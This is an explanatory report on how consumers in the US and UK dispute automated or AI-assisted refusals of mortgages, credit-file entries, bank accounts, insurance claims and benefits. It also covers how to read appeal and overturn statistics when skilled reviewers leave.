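American mortgage lenders can sometimes correct the data behind an automated decision without overruling the model. Fannie Mae, the government-backed company that buys many of the country's home loans from lenders, supplies software that recommends whether a loan qualifies. If a credit file shows a foreclosure that never happened, the lender can mark the entry as incorrect and resubmit the application, and the software then disregards it. The lender can also assess the loan by hand, but this won't help borrowers whose debts exceed the manual limits, which can be stricter.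 Fannie Mae's software has accepted people whose debt payments take up to 50% of their income, while its manual rules have stopped at 36%, or 45% for borrowers with good credit scores and savings.

Whether a lender will reconsider a refusal depends on what the review costs. With the figures used earlier, the lender expects to earn $180 from a borrower like Ana. If an underwriter's review costs $45, a quarter of that, the lender makes money only if more than a quarter of the people who ask are as good a risk as she is. If a program could do the same review for $2, the threshold would fall to one in ninety. Cheap AI could make it worthwhile to reconsider people whose requests lenders now dismiss, provided it considers information beyond the file that led to the refusal.

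When a lender has no underwriters left, an applicant's main recourse is to apply again. She can fix a typing error or ask for less money, and the software decides again within a minute. She can also apply to another lender, which helps when the refusal came from a quirk in the first lender's model. Tomasz, whose new telephone number counted against him, might do well with a competitor. Ana might not, because the next lender may buy the same credit file.

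AI agents are taking on more of the mortgage process, according to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026). Finkelstein (2026) explains in *Wither AI* that the US federal licensing law for loan officers doesn't require an AI loan officer to have a licence, but that other laws and the regulators still call for a responsible person. That person answers to the regulator, however, and doesn't have to take calls from applicants.

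The best argument for automating this work is that it frees underwriters for hard cases. *ING is first Dutch bank to use AI to check mortgage applications* (Darroch, 2026) reports a trial in which ING found that AI helped staff decide on mortgages faster and with fewer errors, and left them more time for complex applications. If software clears 80 files out of 100, the same underwriters can spend five times as long on each of the other 20. If the bank then dismisses four-fifths of the underwriters, each of those files gets only as much time as before. Most lenders don't seem to plan cuts that large. In a survey described in American Banker's *How AI is supporting bank mortgage growth plans*, 29% of banks and credit unions expected to reduce their mortgage staff.

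AI may also help with the usual last step, correcting the system. A company announcement, *ABN AMRO Partners With Taktile to Optimize and Accelerate Credit Policy Changes* (2026), reports that in a 12-week pilot the Dutch bank cut the time it needs to test a change in its credit rules from six months to 24 hours. A lender that learned of a bad rule from a complaint could replace it the same week. But such a test runs the new rule on past applications, and a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. If a rule wrongly refuses everyone with a new telephone number, the lender will have no repayment records for them. To find the mistake, somebody has to lend to a few of them as an experiment or read their complaints.

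A bank can let applicants appeal a refusal without giving them a right to credit. In 2011 Britain's largest banks agreed that small firms refused a loan could appeal to someone at the bank who had not made the decision. An outside reviewer checked how the banks handled the appeals.

### Disputing an entry in a credit file

Ana has firmer rights against the credit bureau. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a dispute runs like this:

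1. Ana tells the bureau that the credit card isn't hers, and why.
2. Within five business days, the bureau notifies the firm that supplied the entry and passes on all the relevant information.
3. The supplier investigates and replies.
4. The bureau deletes or corrects anything that is wrong or that it can't verify, normally within 30 days of the dispute, and tells Ana the result.

A credit bureau has to delete an entry that nobody can verify, which in principle favours the person disputing it. But the bureau and the company that supplied the entry communicate through e-OSCAR, which the law firm Cento Law describes as the online system they use to resolve disputes. The bureau fills in a form with a code for the type of complaint. One code stands for "Claims inaccurate information. Did not provide specific dispute." In a lawsuit filed in January 2025, the CFPB alleged that the bureau Experian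 sometimes used this code for people who had described the error in detail, as Gizmodo reported.

Suppose Ana writes a full page and encloses her old tenancy agreements. The card company may receive only a code meaning that she denies the account is hers. An employee or a program there looks up the account and finds a real card in default, held by someone with almost the same name. The card company's records are correct, because the bureau made the mistake. If the card company confirms the default and the bureau accepts the answer, they have confirmed that the default is real, which Ana never disputed, without checking whether it is hers.

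The form includes identifying details, and anyone who compared the dates of birth or Social Security numbers would see that two people are involved. This dispute therefore doesn't need a rare expert, and software could also make the comparison.

The CFPB alleged that Experian routinely accepted suppliers' answers even when they were improbable or illogical on their face. It also allegedly sent consumers confusing, ambiguous or wrong letters about the results, according to The Paypers. Another allegation, summarized by RegReport (2025), is that Experian failed to match deleted entries with the same debts when they were reported again under another company's name. For example, the card company might delete the default from Ana's file and later sell the old debt to a collection firm, which reports it under its own name. Under the Act, before a deleted entry can return, the supplier has to certify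 that it is accurate, and the bureau then has to notify the consumer. Neither step happens if a program mistakes the returning entry for a new one.

These are allegations in a complaint, not a court's findings. Experian told Fortune that it investigates every dispute thoroughly and took "strong exception" to the accusations. The allegations resemble what the CFPB found across the industry in 2012, when the three large bureaus passed about 85% of disputes to the suppliers and their system did not transmit the documents people had sent in. The bureaus have since added a way to attach documents.

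Courts have asked for more than an exchange of codes. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), a federal appeals court held that a bureau may have to look beyond the supplier when it has reason to doubt the supplier's answer. *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004) concerned the supplier's own duty to investigate. MBNA, a bank, insisted that Linda Johnson was jointly responsible for a card opened by the man she later married. Its staff compared her dispute with the bank's computer record and did not look for the original application or any other document. The jury awarded her $90,300, and the appeals court upheld the award.

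The Act also makes a losing company pay the consumer's lawyer, so lawyers will take cases over small sums. But if Ana complains only to the card company and not to the bureau, she can't sue the card company for a careless investigation. And if she signs up for a bureau's free credit monitoring to see her file, she may accept terms that send later disputes to private arbitration.

To sue in federal court, she also needs to have suffered real harm. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a bureau had compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers and marked those who matched. The class had 8,185 members, but the Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them sue over the false marks, because the bureau had sent only their reports to businesses. Ana can show harm because she was refused a loan. Someone who finds the same kind of error before applying for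 anything may have no case there.

Nobody knows exactly how many disputes end wrongly. In a Federal Trade Commission study released in 2013, 1,001 people checked their credit files with expert help. About one in five got at least one correction, and about one in 20 had errors serious enough that they might have paid more for credit. The Commission later went back to 121 people whose disputes the bureaus had not fully accepted, and 84 still believed their file contained an error. They could be mistaken, but they had checked more carefully than most people do.

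The bureaus' incentives explain this better than staff cuts do. The bureaus earn their money from lenders, who want complete files quickly, and a consumer who is unhappy with a bureau can't take her file to another one. Staff cuts explain little, since the bureaus were already exchanging coded forms with their suppliers in the 1990s.

### When the bank may not say why

Samir, another invented person, owns a restaurant in Leeds. He sells old kitchen equipment for £9,000 in cash and pays the money into his account along with his usual takings. His bank's software flags the deposit, and the next morning his card stops working. Staff at the branch tell him they can't discuss the matter. Six weeks later the bank closes the account.

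A British bank that suspects money comes from crime has to report it to the National Crime Agency, and it generally can't move the money without the agency's consent. The agency has seven working days to refuse. A refusal blocks the money for another 31 days, and a court can extend that by months. An employee who reveals the report in a way likely to harm an investigation commits the crime of tipping off. In the United States, a bank may not reveal, directly or indirectly, that it has filed a suspicious activity report.

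Both rules require less secrecy than customers encounter. The American rule keeps the report confidential but not the transactions behind it, so a bank can still ask a customer where a deposit came from. Some closures involve no report. But employees need training to know what they may say, and one who isn't sure can protect herself by saying nothing.

Other laws do require banks to give reasons, with some exceptions. Consumers who live legally in the EU have a right to a basic payment account, a rare example of a right to a financial service. A bank that refuses one must give the specific reason in writing and explain how to complain, unless this would conflict with national security, public policy or the rules against money laundering. In Britain, a bank closing an account opened since 28 April 2026 must normally give 90 days' notice and a specific explanation, but there are exceptions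 for suspected crime, so Samir might get neither.

#### The ombudsman who can see the file

Samir can still contest the closure. If the bank rejects his complaint or takes longer than eight weeks, he can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes with financial firms for British consumers and small businesses, free of charge. The ombudsman can require the bank to hand over its evidence and can accept it in confidence, so someone independent can check the bank's reason even if Samir is allowed to see only a summary.

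The ombudsman can find out whether the bank's terms allowed it to close the account at once, whether it held the money longer than it had to, and whether anyone read the receipts Samir sent. If the bank got any of these wrong, Samir may get compensation. But he can't answer an accusation he hasn't seen, so his best course is to explain every unusual payment. He can do that for ten large deposits but not for 4,000 cash sales.

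A shared fraud record is easier to challenge than an account closure. British banks can put a marker against a customer's name in a database run by Cifas, a fraud-prevention body, and other banks may then turn the customer away for years. To add a marker, a bank needs evidence clear enough that it could confidently report the customer to the police. It can close an account on much less, so an ombudsman may uphold the closure and still tell the bank to remove the marker.

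#### What a court can ask

The leading English case is *Shah v HSBC Private Bank*. Jayesh Shah blamed the bank for more than $300 million in losses after it delayed his payments and wouldn't explain why. A judge first dismissed most of his claim without a trial. In 2010 the Court of Appeal reversed this, holding that a customer can require the bank to prove that it suspected money laundering. The bank's reporting officer gave evidence at the trial, the bank proved its suspicion, and Shah lost in 2012. The judge also accepted that the bank's contract implicitly allowed it to withhold information.

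Shah got a hearing, but only on the very narrow question of whether the suspicion was genuine. English law counts a suspicion as genuine if the person thought there was a "more than fanciful" possibility of crime, even if the suspicion was unreasonable. Customers sometimes get further. In *Lonsdale v National Westminster Bank* (2018), a barrister whose bank had frozen and closed his accounts persuaded the High Court to let his claim go to trial. The court also ordered the bank to let him see its reports, because the bank had not shown that this would harm any investigation.

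Automation makes the narrow question more useful to customers, because a person has to hold the suspicion. Jaap van der Molen, ABN Amro's head of financial crime, told a conference that AI could in theory build an entire case file, leaving analysts to verify the results, according to DutchNews' *Banks expect to cut 2,600 money laundering check jobs* (2025). If an analyst approves forty such files a day, a customer's lawyer could fairly ask whether the analyst suspected anyone or only accepted the AI's results. A bank that can't produce a witness who understood the file would have trouble defending a claim like Shah's, though this helps only customers who can afford to sue.

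From 10 July 2027, the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will give customers stronger rights. Banks may use automated processes, including AI, to decide whether to accept or keep a customer, but only with meaningful human intervention. The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision. These rights don't cover a bank's decision to report a suspicion to the authorities, which it still can't discuss with the customer.

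#### Why banks close too many accounts

Wrongly closing an account costs a bank little. Suppose an account like Samir's earns it £300 a year. By contrast, the Dutch central bank fined ABN Amro €8.5 million in July 2026 for failing to monitor some high-risk customers properly, and illustrated the failings with five customer files (DNB, 2026). A compliance manager who compares those figures will close the account whenever she has doubts.

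The Dutch national audit office found that money-laundering checks can lead to refused accounts, particularly for people with Middle Eastern or eastern European names, according to DutchNews' *ING to cut 1,250 jobs worldwide, many in anti-money laundering* (2026). Businesses that rely on cash have the same difficulty. The central bank, DNB, now also presses banks to avoid these problems. Its *Integrity supervision in focus* includes a follow-up examination of how banks counter discrimination and a survey of whether they apply the money-laundering law in proportion to the risk.

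American customers have fewer ways to object. Account contracts often let the bank close an account at any time and send disputes to arbitration. If the bank reports the closure to a company such as ChexSystems, which keeps files on people's bank accounts, the customer can dispute that entry under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, as Ana can with her default. The dispute may get the entry removed, but it won't reopen the account.

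### Which staff are leaving

Financial companies have announced some of their clearest staff cuts in compliance departments. The large Dutch banks employ about 13,000 people on money-laundering checks, roughly a fifth of their staff, and in October 2025 they expected to cut around 2,600 of these jobs within two years, DutchNews reported. ABN Amro's chief executive, Marguerite Bérard, thought AI could reduce such posts at her bank by up to 35%, according to Brussels Signal (2025). In March 2026 ING announced about 1,250 job cuts worldwide, some of them in its customer-check department, which has roughly 6,000 employees according to NL Times (2026). ING's stated reason is that technology can automate repetitive checks (Eurofound, *ING, Internal restructuring in Netherlands*, 2026).

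The banks have a case for the cuts, because they hired heavily to clear backlogs after expensive prosecutions and those backlogs are gone. Van der Molen pointed out that Dutch banks spend €1.4 billion a year on a system that helped the authorities seize about €400 million in 2024. Many of the people leaving followed fixed procedures, and customers who had to explain a birthday present to them may not regret the cuts. The harm depends on who stays. A small team that can tell a restaurant's takings from laundered money would treat Samir better than a large team that can't.

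Standard Chartered plans to cut 15% of its corporate function roles by 2030, more than 7,000 jobs, and its chief executive spoke of replacing "lower-value human capital" (*StanChart to cut over 7,000 jobs, boost AI*, Aaj News, 2026). These functions include risk and compliance (The Next Web, 2026). Barclays announced 5,000 cuts in October 2026, about 5% of its workforce. *AI is coming for bankers* (Cameron, 2026) reports that 60% of the cuts are in support functions, including software developers. Developers seldom speak to customers, but a bank needs some of them to work out why its software refused someone. Barclays also says it will spend £150 million on its employees' skills by 2030.

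Wells Fargo now uses AI to write memos on borrowers' creditworthiness, according to The Next Web's *Wall Street's six largest banks cut 15,000 jobs*. The bank's workforce fell from 275,000 in 2019 to just over 210,000 in late 2025, but much of that decline happened before such tools existed. The digital lender Chime cited AI when it laid off a tenth of its staff. Adams (2026), in *The lessons Chime and Visa's layoffs have for banks*, argues that AI makes some work less necessary by changing how customers reach financial products, and that bots usually don't replace workers directly.

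Insurers are mostly cutting staff who answer the phone and process simple claims. Ergo, part of Munich Re, expects to lose about 1,000 posts in Germany by the end of 2030 without forced redundancies, according to Claims Journal (2026). Allianz's travel insurance arm is preparing to cut 1,500 to 1,800 jobs, and The Next Web's *Allianz to cut up to 1,800 jobs* puts most of them in call centres. Chubb wants to automate 85% of its major underwriting and claims processes and cut its headcount by around 20% over three to four years, PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported. Most of the reduction should come from people leaving voluntarily, according to Recamara, in *Chubb CEO signals significant workforce reductions as AI strategy accelerates*. Voluntary departures are easier on employees, but the company can't choose whose knowledge it loses.

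The American insurer Travelers has described what replaces its staff in the most detail. Its claims call centres have a third fewer people, and it is merging four centres into two, according to Carrier Management (2026). More than half of its claims can now be processed without an employee, and customers choose this option about two-thirds of the time, so roughly a third of its 1.5 million claims a year are handled this way. An AI voice assistant takes the first call. OpenAI (2026), which supplies the technology, reports that 90% of customers complete their claim with it. Travelers says that callers can speak to a person at any point and that it is retraining call-centre employees for other roles.

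This is probably an improvement for a policyholder with a dented car. Someone who thinks the insurer's $2,000 should have been $5,000 needs a claims adjuster to reassess the damage, and a shorter queue for simple claims could give adjusters more time for disputes like hers. The number of adjusters matters more to her than the number of people answering phones.

In underwriting, Travelers uses a model to score every home insurance account at renewal and send the riskiest to underwriters with an AI-written summary. Underwriters spend 30% less time on each account they review. They never see accounts the model wrongly scores as safe, which doesn't harm those customers. When the model wrongly scores an account as risky, an underwriter reviews it, but the summary may omit a fact in the customer's favor, such as a new roof.

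Some of these companies may be crediting AI with cuts they would have made anyway. Barclays' chief executive called AI "the icing on the cake, not the cake", and Cameron quotes a professor who thinks it would be wrong to attribute all 5,000 cuts to it. American Banker's *Bankers say AI is not eating jobs, yet* reports a 2026 survey of 206 American bank executives in which only 3% said AI had led to workforce reductions at their firms, although a third of those at large national banks expected significant reductions within a year. The cause makes no difference to Ana or Samir. Companies usually count these jobs by department, so an outsider can't tell how many of the people leaving handled complaints.

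### The bodies outside

If the company won't correct a mistake, the customer has to find someone who can force it to. Britain has an ombudsman for this, while the United States relies on regulators and lawsuits.

| | CFPB (United States) | Financial Ombudsman Service (United Kingdom) |
|---|---|---|
| Decides one person's complaint | No, it forwards the complaint to the company | Yes |
| Can make a company pay | By suing or taking enforcement action, usually on behalf of many people | Yes, over £400,000 in some cases, and the decision binds the company if the customer accepts it |
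| Source of money | The Federal Reserve, up to a ceiling that Congress sets | A levy on financial firms and a fee for most cases |

The CFPB expects companies to answer a complaint within 15 days, or 60 in difficult cases, but the company writes the answer itself. The agency is more useful when many people have the same problem, because it can inspect a bureau's internal systems, which Ana can't do, and seek refunds for everyone affected.

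The CFPB's capacity to do this is in doubt. The Trump administration first tried to dismiss up to 90% of the agency's employees and then proposed to cut about two-thirds, a plan that a federal appeals court blocked on 19 June 2026 (Reuters, *US appeals court blocks Trump admin from enacting new plans*, 2026). In July a judge approved an agreement between the agency and its union that pauses mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026). Employees can still resign, and in 2025 Congress cut the ceiling on the agency's funding by almost half.

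An internal CFPB memo of April 2025 also called for halving the number of company examinations. It kept errors by firms that supply data to credit bureaus a high priority, which may be of some help to Ana, although her error came from the bureau's matching. State attorneys general can also enforce the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but their offices would have to build up the knowledge of bureaus' matching software that the CFPB already has.

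The Financial Ombudsman Service decides what is fair and reasonable in each case, taking the law and the regulator's rules into account. It can tell a credit bureau or lender to correct a record. It rarely makes a lender grant a loan, but it can tell one to reconsider an application properly. In July 2025 the British government proposed to narrow its discretion, so that a firm that had followed the regulator's rules would count as having acted fairly. That could hurt someone in Tomasz's position, whose lender may not have broken any rules.

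Firms pay the service a fee for most cases, so its income rises with the number of complaints, while the CFPB's income does not. The service still has to find and train staff, and its workload changes quickly. It received about 300,000 new complaints in the year to March 2025, around 50% more than the year before, and a large share concerned car finance. A person with an unusual complaint about a scoring model waits in the same queue as those cases.

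When an ombudsman takes up a borrower's complaint, a lender that has lost its experts may be unable to explain the credit score. The ombudsman can decide on the available evidence and take into account the lender's failure to supply requested information, so the lender can lose for that reason.

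## What appeal figures can and cannot show

Ombudsmen, tribunals, regulators and insurers publish figures on how often challenges succeed, and both critics and defenders of automated decisions quote them. American health insurers reverse four in five of the refusals that patients appeal, which their critics can cite. Insurers can reply that patients leave almost nine in ten refusals unchallenged. Both figures are correct, but neither shows how many refusals were wrong.

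The critic quotes the overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that a reviewer reverses in whole or in part. The insurer quotes the appeal rate, the share of adverse decisions that somebody appeals.

### American health insurance

The largest set of figures comes from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide Medicare benefits. Doctors must get the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before giving some treatments. The health policy research organisation KFF reports in its annual analysis, *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), that insurers refused 4.1 million requests in whole or part that year. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

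Not all of these refusals were automated. Insurers use software, including AI, to review requests, but they don't have to report which refusals came from software and which a doctor made alone. The arithmetic below applies to both kinds.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage in 2025. They reversed 47% in Medicaid managed care, where states pay private insurers to run Medicaid, and 43% in plans sold on the federal Affordable Care Act (ACA) Marketplace.

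The Medicare Advantage reversal rate probably didn't fall from 81% to 67% in a year. The 2024 figure pools all appeals. The 2025 figure leaves out urgent requests and covers six large insurers, whose rates KFF weighted by membership because insurers don't have to publish the number of appeals. Weighting alone can change the result substantially. Suppose two insurers have a million members each. One receives 1,000 appeals and reverses 900 denials, and the other receives 100 appeals and reverses 40. Together they reversed 940 of 1,100, or 85%, but the average weighted by membership is 65%.

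Missing counts cause a simpler problem too. An insurer that reports reversing 0% of appeals may have rejected 500 of them or received none.

### British benefits and financial complaints

Britain's social security tribunal decided about 20,000 cases at hearings between April and June 2026, and claimants won 60% of them, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). They won 67% of hearings about Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of disability, and 45% of those about Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes.

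A case manager at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decides each Personal Independence Payment (PIP) claim after a health professional's assessment, so these aren't automated decisions either. But DWP tracks the same claims from the first decision to the tribunal, which few organisations do. Claimants must ask DWP to reconsider a decision before they can appeal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) covers 3.6 million first decisions made between January 2021 and December 2025.

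| What happened | Out of every 1,000 first decisions |
|---|---|
| The claimant asked DWP to reconsider | About 200 |
| DWP changed the award | About 30 |
| The claimant appealed to the tribunal | About 70 |
| DWP gave way before the hearing | About 13 |
| The claimant won at a hearing | About 30 |

Tribunals overturn 3% of DWP's first decisions and 65% of those they hear, so DWP and a charity can truthfully cite different figures. The 3% is a share of all first decisions, including the 54% that awarded the benefit. The 65% leaves out everyone who gave up before a hearing.

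The Financial Ombudsman Service has upheld roughly a third of the complaints it resolved in recent years, and that share depends heavily on who complains. Suppose customers bring 1,000 complaints and the ombudsman upholds 400. If a claims firm then brings 1,000 weaker complaints and the ombudsman upholds 200, the overall rate falls from 40% to 30%, even though lenders' treatment of customers has not improved.

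The CFPB only forwards complaints to companies, so it has no equivalent rate, and the companies supply its figures on relief. The relief reported by the three big credit bureaus fell sharply between 2019 and 2021, then rebounded at two of them a year later. The accuracy of millions of credit files can't have changed that fast, so those figures mainly reflect how the bureaus handled complaints.

### How many refusals were wrong

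Out of every 1,000 Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, insurers reversed 93 on appeal and upheld 22, and nobody appealed the other 885. Even if every appeal reached the right answer, the share of refusals that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if all 885 unappealed refusals were right, to 97.8%, if they were all wrong.

If *a* is the appeal rate and *o* is the overturn rate, the share of wrong decisions lies between *a* × *o* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *o*). The width of this range is 1 − *a*, the share of decisions that nobody appealed. A higher overturn rate raises both limits but doesn't narrow the range.

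In a 2023 lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the plaintiffs treated an overturn rate as an error rate. The case concerned nH Predict, a program from the company's subsidiary naviHealth that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. The plaintiffs alleged that the program was wrong 90% of the time, on the grounds that patients who appealed won more than 90% of their cases. They also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions. Even if both figures are correct, the true error rate could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%, because the overturn rate doesn't cover patients who didn't appeal.

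Better data on this kind of care came out in 2026, when the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) published *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. The report examines requests for skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. It shows that naviHealth handled half of these requests in June 2024, and that insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth refusals that patients appealed. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) presents the inspector general's figures for nursing facilities alongside those for two more expensive kinds of care.

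| | Skilled nursing facility | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term care hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of requests refused | 12% | 54% | 65% |
| Appeal rate | 18% | 31% | 36% |
| Overturn rate | 95% | 43% | 36% |
| Known reversals, as a share of refusals | 17% | 13% | 13% |
| Possible share of wrong refusals | 17% to 99% | 13% to 82% | 13% to 77% |

Nursing facilities have by far the worst overturn rate, but patients who asked for a long-term care hospital were four times as likely as those who asked for a nursing facility to be refused and later approved. Out of every 1,000 requests, insurers refused and later approved about 84 for long-term care hospitals, 72 for rehabilitation and 21 for nursing facilities. Known reversals make up a similar share of refusals for all three, but insurers refuse far more requests for the first two. The first refusal delayed care by five or six days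 on average, and many patients pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital.

Averages also hide the differences between companies. Overturn rates for rehabilitation ranged from 14% to 86%, the American Hospital Association noted.

### Who appeals

The range for Medicare Advantage would shrink if wrongly refused people were more likely to appeal than others. The share of wrong refusals overall could then be at most 80.7%, the share among people who appealed. This assumption is reasonable because a doctor's office has limited time and will probably appeal where its evidence is strongest.

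Figures from traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, fit this explanation. In 2022 people appealed 19.6% of refusals of non-emergency ambulance trips and won 26.3% of those appeals. They appealed only 1.5% of refusals of certain medical equipment and supplies but won 63.9%. The few who appealed equipment refusals probably had good cases. However, a supplier can send in a corrected request instead of appealing, and the appeal figures don't include these corrections.

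The cases people appeal may not be their strongest. Appealing takes energy, and the sickest patients have the least. The amount at stake also matters, so a family may appeal a weak case about a $43,000 hospital stay and ignore a strong one about a $300 brace.

An auditor can avoid this problem by picking refusals at random, whether or not anyone appealed them. The HHS inspector general did this with 2019 refusals from 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* found that 13% of the refused prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers should also have paid 18% of the claims they refused for care that patients had already received, according to the American Hospital Association's *OIG Medicare Advantage coverage denials raise health care access concerns* (2022).

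The 13% error rate is near the bottom of the possible range, which should reassure people who read the overturn rate as an error rate. It is less reassuring about appeals. The Medicare Rights Center reported that the insurers had reversed 3% of the prior authorisation refusals. Even if all of those were wrong, 10 out of every 13 wrong refusals stood.

The audit is hard to reconcile with the newer appeal figures, in which insurers reversed 9.3% of all refusals. If 13% of refusals were still wrong in 2024, and insurers reversed only wrong ones, appeals would have corrected about 70% of the mistakes. An improvement that large in five years seems unlikely. Insurers may have made more mistakes in 2024, or many of the refusals they reversed may have been correct when they were first issued.

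### Refusals that were right on the file

Suppose an insurer covers a back operation only after six weeks of physiotherapy. Helen has done the six weeks, but her surgeon forgets to send the physiotherapist's notes. The insurer refuses, then approves the operation when the surgeon appeals and encloses the notes. The refusal was correct based on the documents the insurer had, even though Helen had met the requirement.

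An analyst should count Helen's case as an error when measuring whether patients got what they were entitled to, but not when measuring whether the software applied the rule correctly. Even if the software did apply the rule correctly, the insurer may be at fault, since it could have asked for the notes. HHS OIG's *High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans* (2023) reports that some states said their Medicaid insurers had refused requests without first asking for missing information.

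American insurers don't publish the reasons for their reversals, so KFF can say only that missing paperwork is one possible explanation. DWP records the reasons but doesn't routinely publish them. *Personal Independence Payment* (Davies, 2024), a minister's answer to a question in Parliament, gave the main reason for each PIP decision that the tribunal had overturned.

| Main reason | 2015 | January to September 2023 |
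|---|---|---|
| New documents | 9% | 1% |
| What the claimant said at the hearing | 67% | 37% |
| A different conclusion on substantially the same facts | 13% | 56% |
| Other | 10% | 6% |

New documents explain very few of the recent reversals. In more than half, the tribunal had much the same information as DWP and disagreed with it, so critics have better grounds for blaming DWP's decisions than an insurer's when appeals succeed. But DWP recorded only one reason per case, and a case in which the tribunal believed a claimant partly because of how she answered questions could fall under either of the two larger headings.

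Hearings are still important because in more than a third of the overturned decisions, the claimant won mainly by telling the panel something in person. A reviewer who only reread the file, or reran the program on it, would have missed those cases.

### How the overturn rate falls when skilled reviewers leave

So far the arithmetic has assumed that reviewers get every appeal right. Suppose instead that a share *w* of appealed decisions are wrong. The reviewer catches a share *s* of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses a share *f* of the right ones. Then

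overturn rate = *w* × *s* + (1 − *w*) × *f*.

Suppose an organisation receives 1,000 appeals a year, of which 600 concern wrong decisions, so *w* is 0.6. Its reviewers reverse 5% of right decisions. It replaces its experienced reviewers with new ones, and *s* drops from 0.9 to 0.4.

| Result of 1,000 appeals | Experienced reviewers | New reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions corrected | 540 | 240 |
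| Wrong decisions upheld | 60 | 360 |
| Right decisions reversed | 20 | 20 |
| Right decisions upheld | 380 | 380 |
| Overturn rate | 56% | 26% |

The overturn rate has more than halved, but the original decisions are just as inaccurate as before, and 300 more people a year lose appeals they should have won. The organisation could announce that its software had become more accurate, and an outsider with only the published rate couldn't refute it. With the experienced reviewers still in place, an overturn rate of 26% would have meant that about 25% of appealed decisions were wrong, but the actual share is 60%.

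The overturn rate can fall even while decisions get worse. If the software deteriorates until 80% of appealed decisions are wrong, the overturn rate under the new reviewers will be 33%, below the old 56%.

A middling reversal rate doesn't show that reviewers judge appeals well, either. Reviewers who decided every case by coin toss would reverse about half, however many of the original decisions were wrong. The 47% rate in Medicaid managed care is close to that. Nothing suggests that those insurers decide appeals at random, but the percentage alone can't rule it out.

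At DWP, a change in reviewers' work did affect the rate, although in the opposite direction. In 2019 its staff began contacting claimants during reconsideration to ask for more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that led to a changed award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. First decisions may also have become worse that year, but hardly by enough to explain the rise. The rate later fell, and was 26% in the quarter ending April 2026.

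Adding staff doesn't necessarily have the same effect as improving enquiries. Since October 2025 DWP has cleared more PIP reconsiderations than it received. In *Personal Independence Payment*, another ministerial answer, Timms (2026) linked this to an increase in decision-making staff. By April the median wait for a new claimant had fallen to 43 days. The overall share of changed awards stayed close to its level over the past four years. Among reconsiderations of the most recent first decisions, it rose from 11% to 16% in a year, but those figures include only cases that DWP had finished by March. The extra staff clearly shortened the queue, but it is uncertain whether they also catch more mistakes.

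### A lower chance of success deters appeals

People are less likely to appeal if they expect to lose. Suppose an appeal costs someone $250 in unpaid time, phone calls and copies of records, and that good claims succeeded 90% of the time before the expert reviewers left and succeed 40% of the time now. Before, it was worth appealing a wrong refusal of more than about $278. Now the refusal has to be for more than $625, so someone wrongly refused $500 would have appealed before but won't now.

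Suppose appeals fall from 1,000 to 500 a year after the expert staff are cut. If the new reviewers overturn 26% of those appeals, they reverse 130 decisions a year, whereas the old team reversed 560, or 56%. An executive who sees half as many appeals and a lower overturn rate may well conclude that customers are happier.

DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) provides some evidence that people do think this way. It reports on interviews DWP commissioned with 37 PIP claimants, some of whom had not asked for a reconsideration. Some of those who hadn't asked said they were exhausted or believed that asking wouldn't change the outcome. Others couldn't remember the letter mentioning that they could dispute the decision. So few interviews can't establish how common each reason is, but everyone who didn't ask would appear in the statistics as having accepted the decision.

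Expected success is not the only influence on how many people appeal. The British tribunal received 55% more social security appeals between April and June 2026 than a year earlier, but claimants won 60% of hearings in both periods. DWP had been refusing more claims. Excluding withdrawn claims, the share of new PIP claims that led to an award fell from 43% to 37% over the year to April 2026. DWP had also cleared a backlog of reconsiderations, which let more people go on to the tribunal. Appeals can therefore rise because decisions get worse, because they get stricter, or because the office handles reconsiderations faster.

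The tribunal now has about 129,000 cases waiting, and the cases it finished that spring took 37 weeks on average. Such waits may put off claimants who would have won. The British legal charity JUSTICE worries about people dropping out between stages, and its *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* recommends that an appeal go to the tribunal automatically if DWP's own review does not settle it in the claimant's favour.

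### Automatic external review

When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care has no such federal rule. In 2019 Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 82% of appealed refusals, while the Medicaid insurers that the inspector general examined reversed 36%. The inspector general suggested that automatic review may cause part of the difference, because insurers look at a file more carefully when they know an outsider will see it.

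The later stages fit this idea. The independent reviewer reversed only 9% of the Medicare Advantage cases it received, presumably because insurers had already reversed their weakest refusals. Some states offer Medicaid patients an outside medical review, and those reviewers reversed 46% of the refusals they considered. But patients in those states requested a review of only 5% of the refusals that insurers had upheld. Insurers rejected 64 of every 100 Medicaid appeals. If outside reviewers had considered all 64 and reversed 46% of them, another 29 patients would have won. The true number would probably be lower, since people who ask for a further review tend to have better cases.

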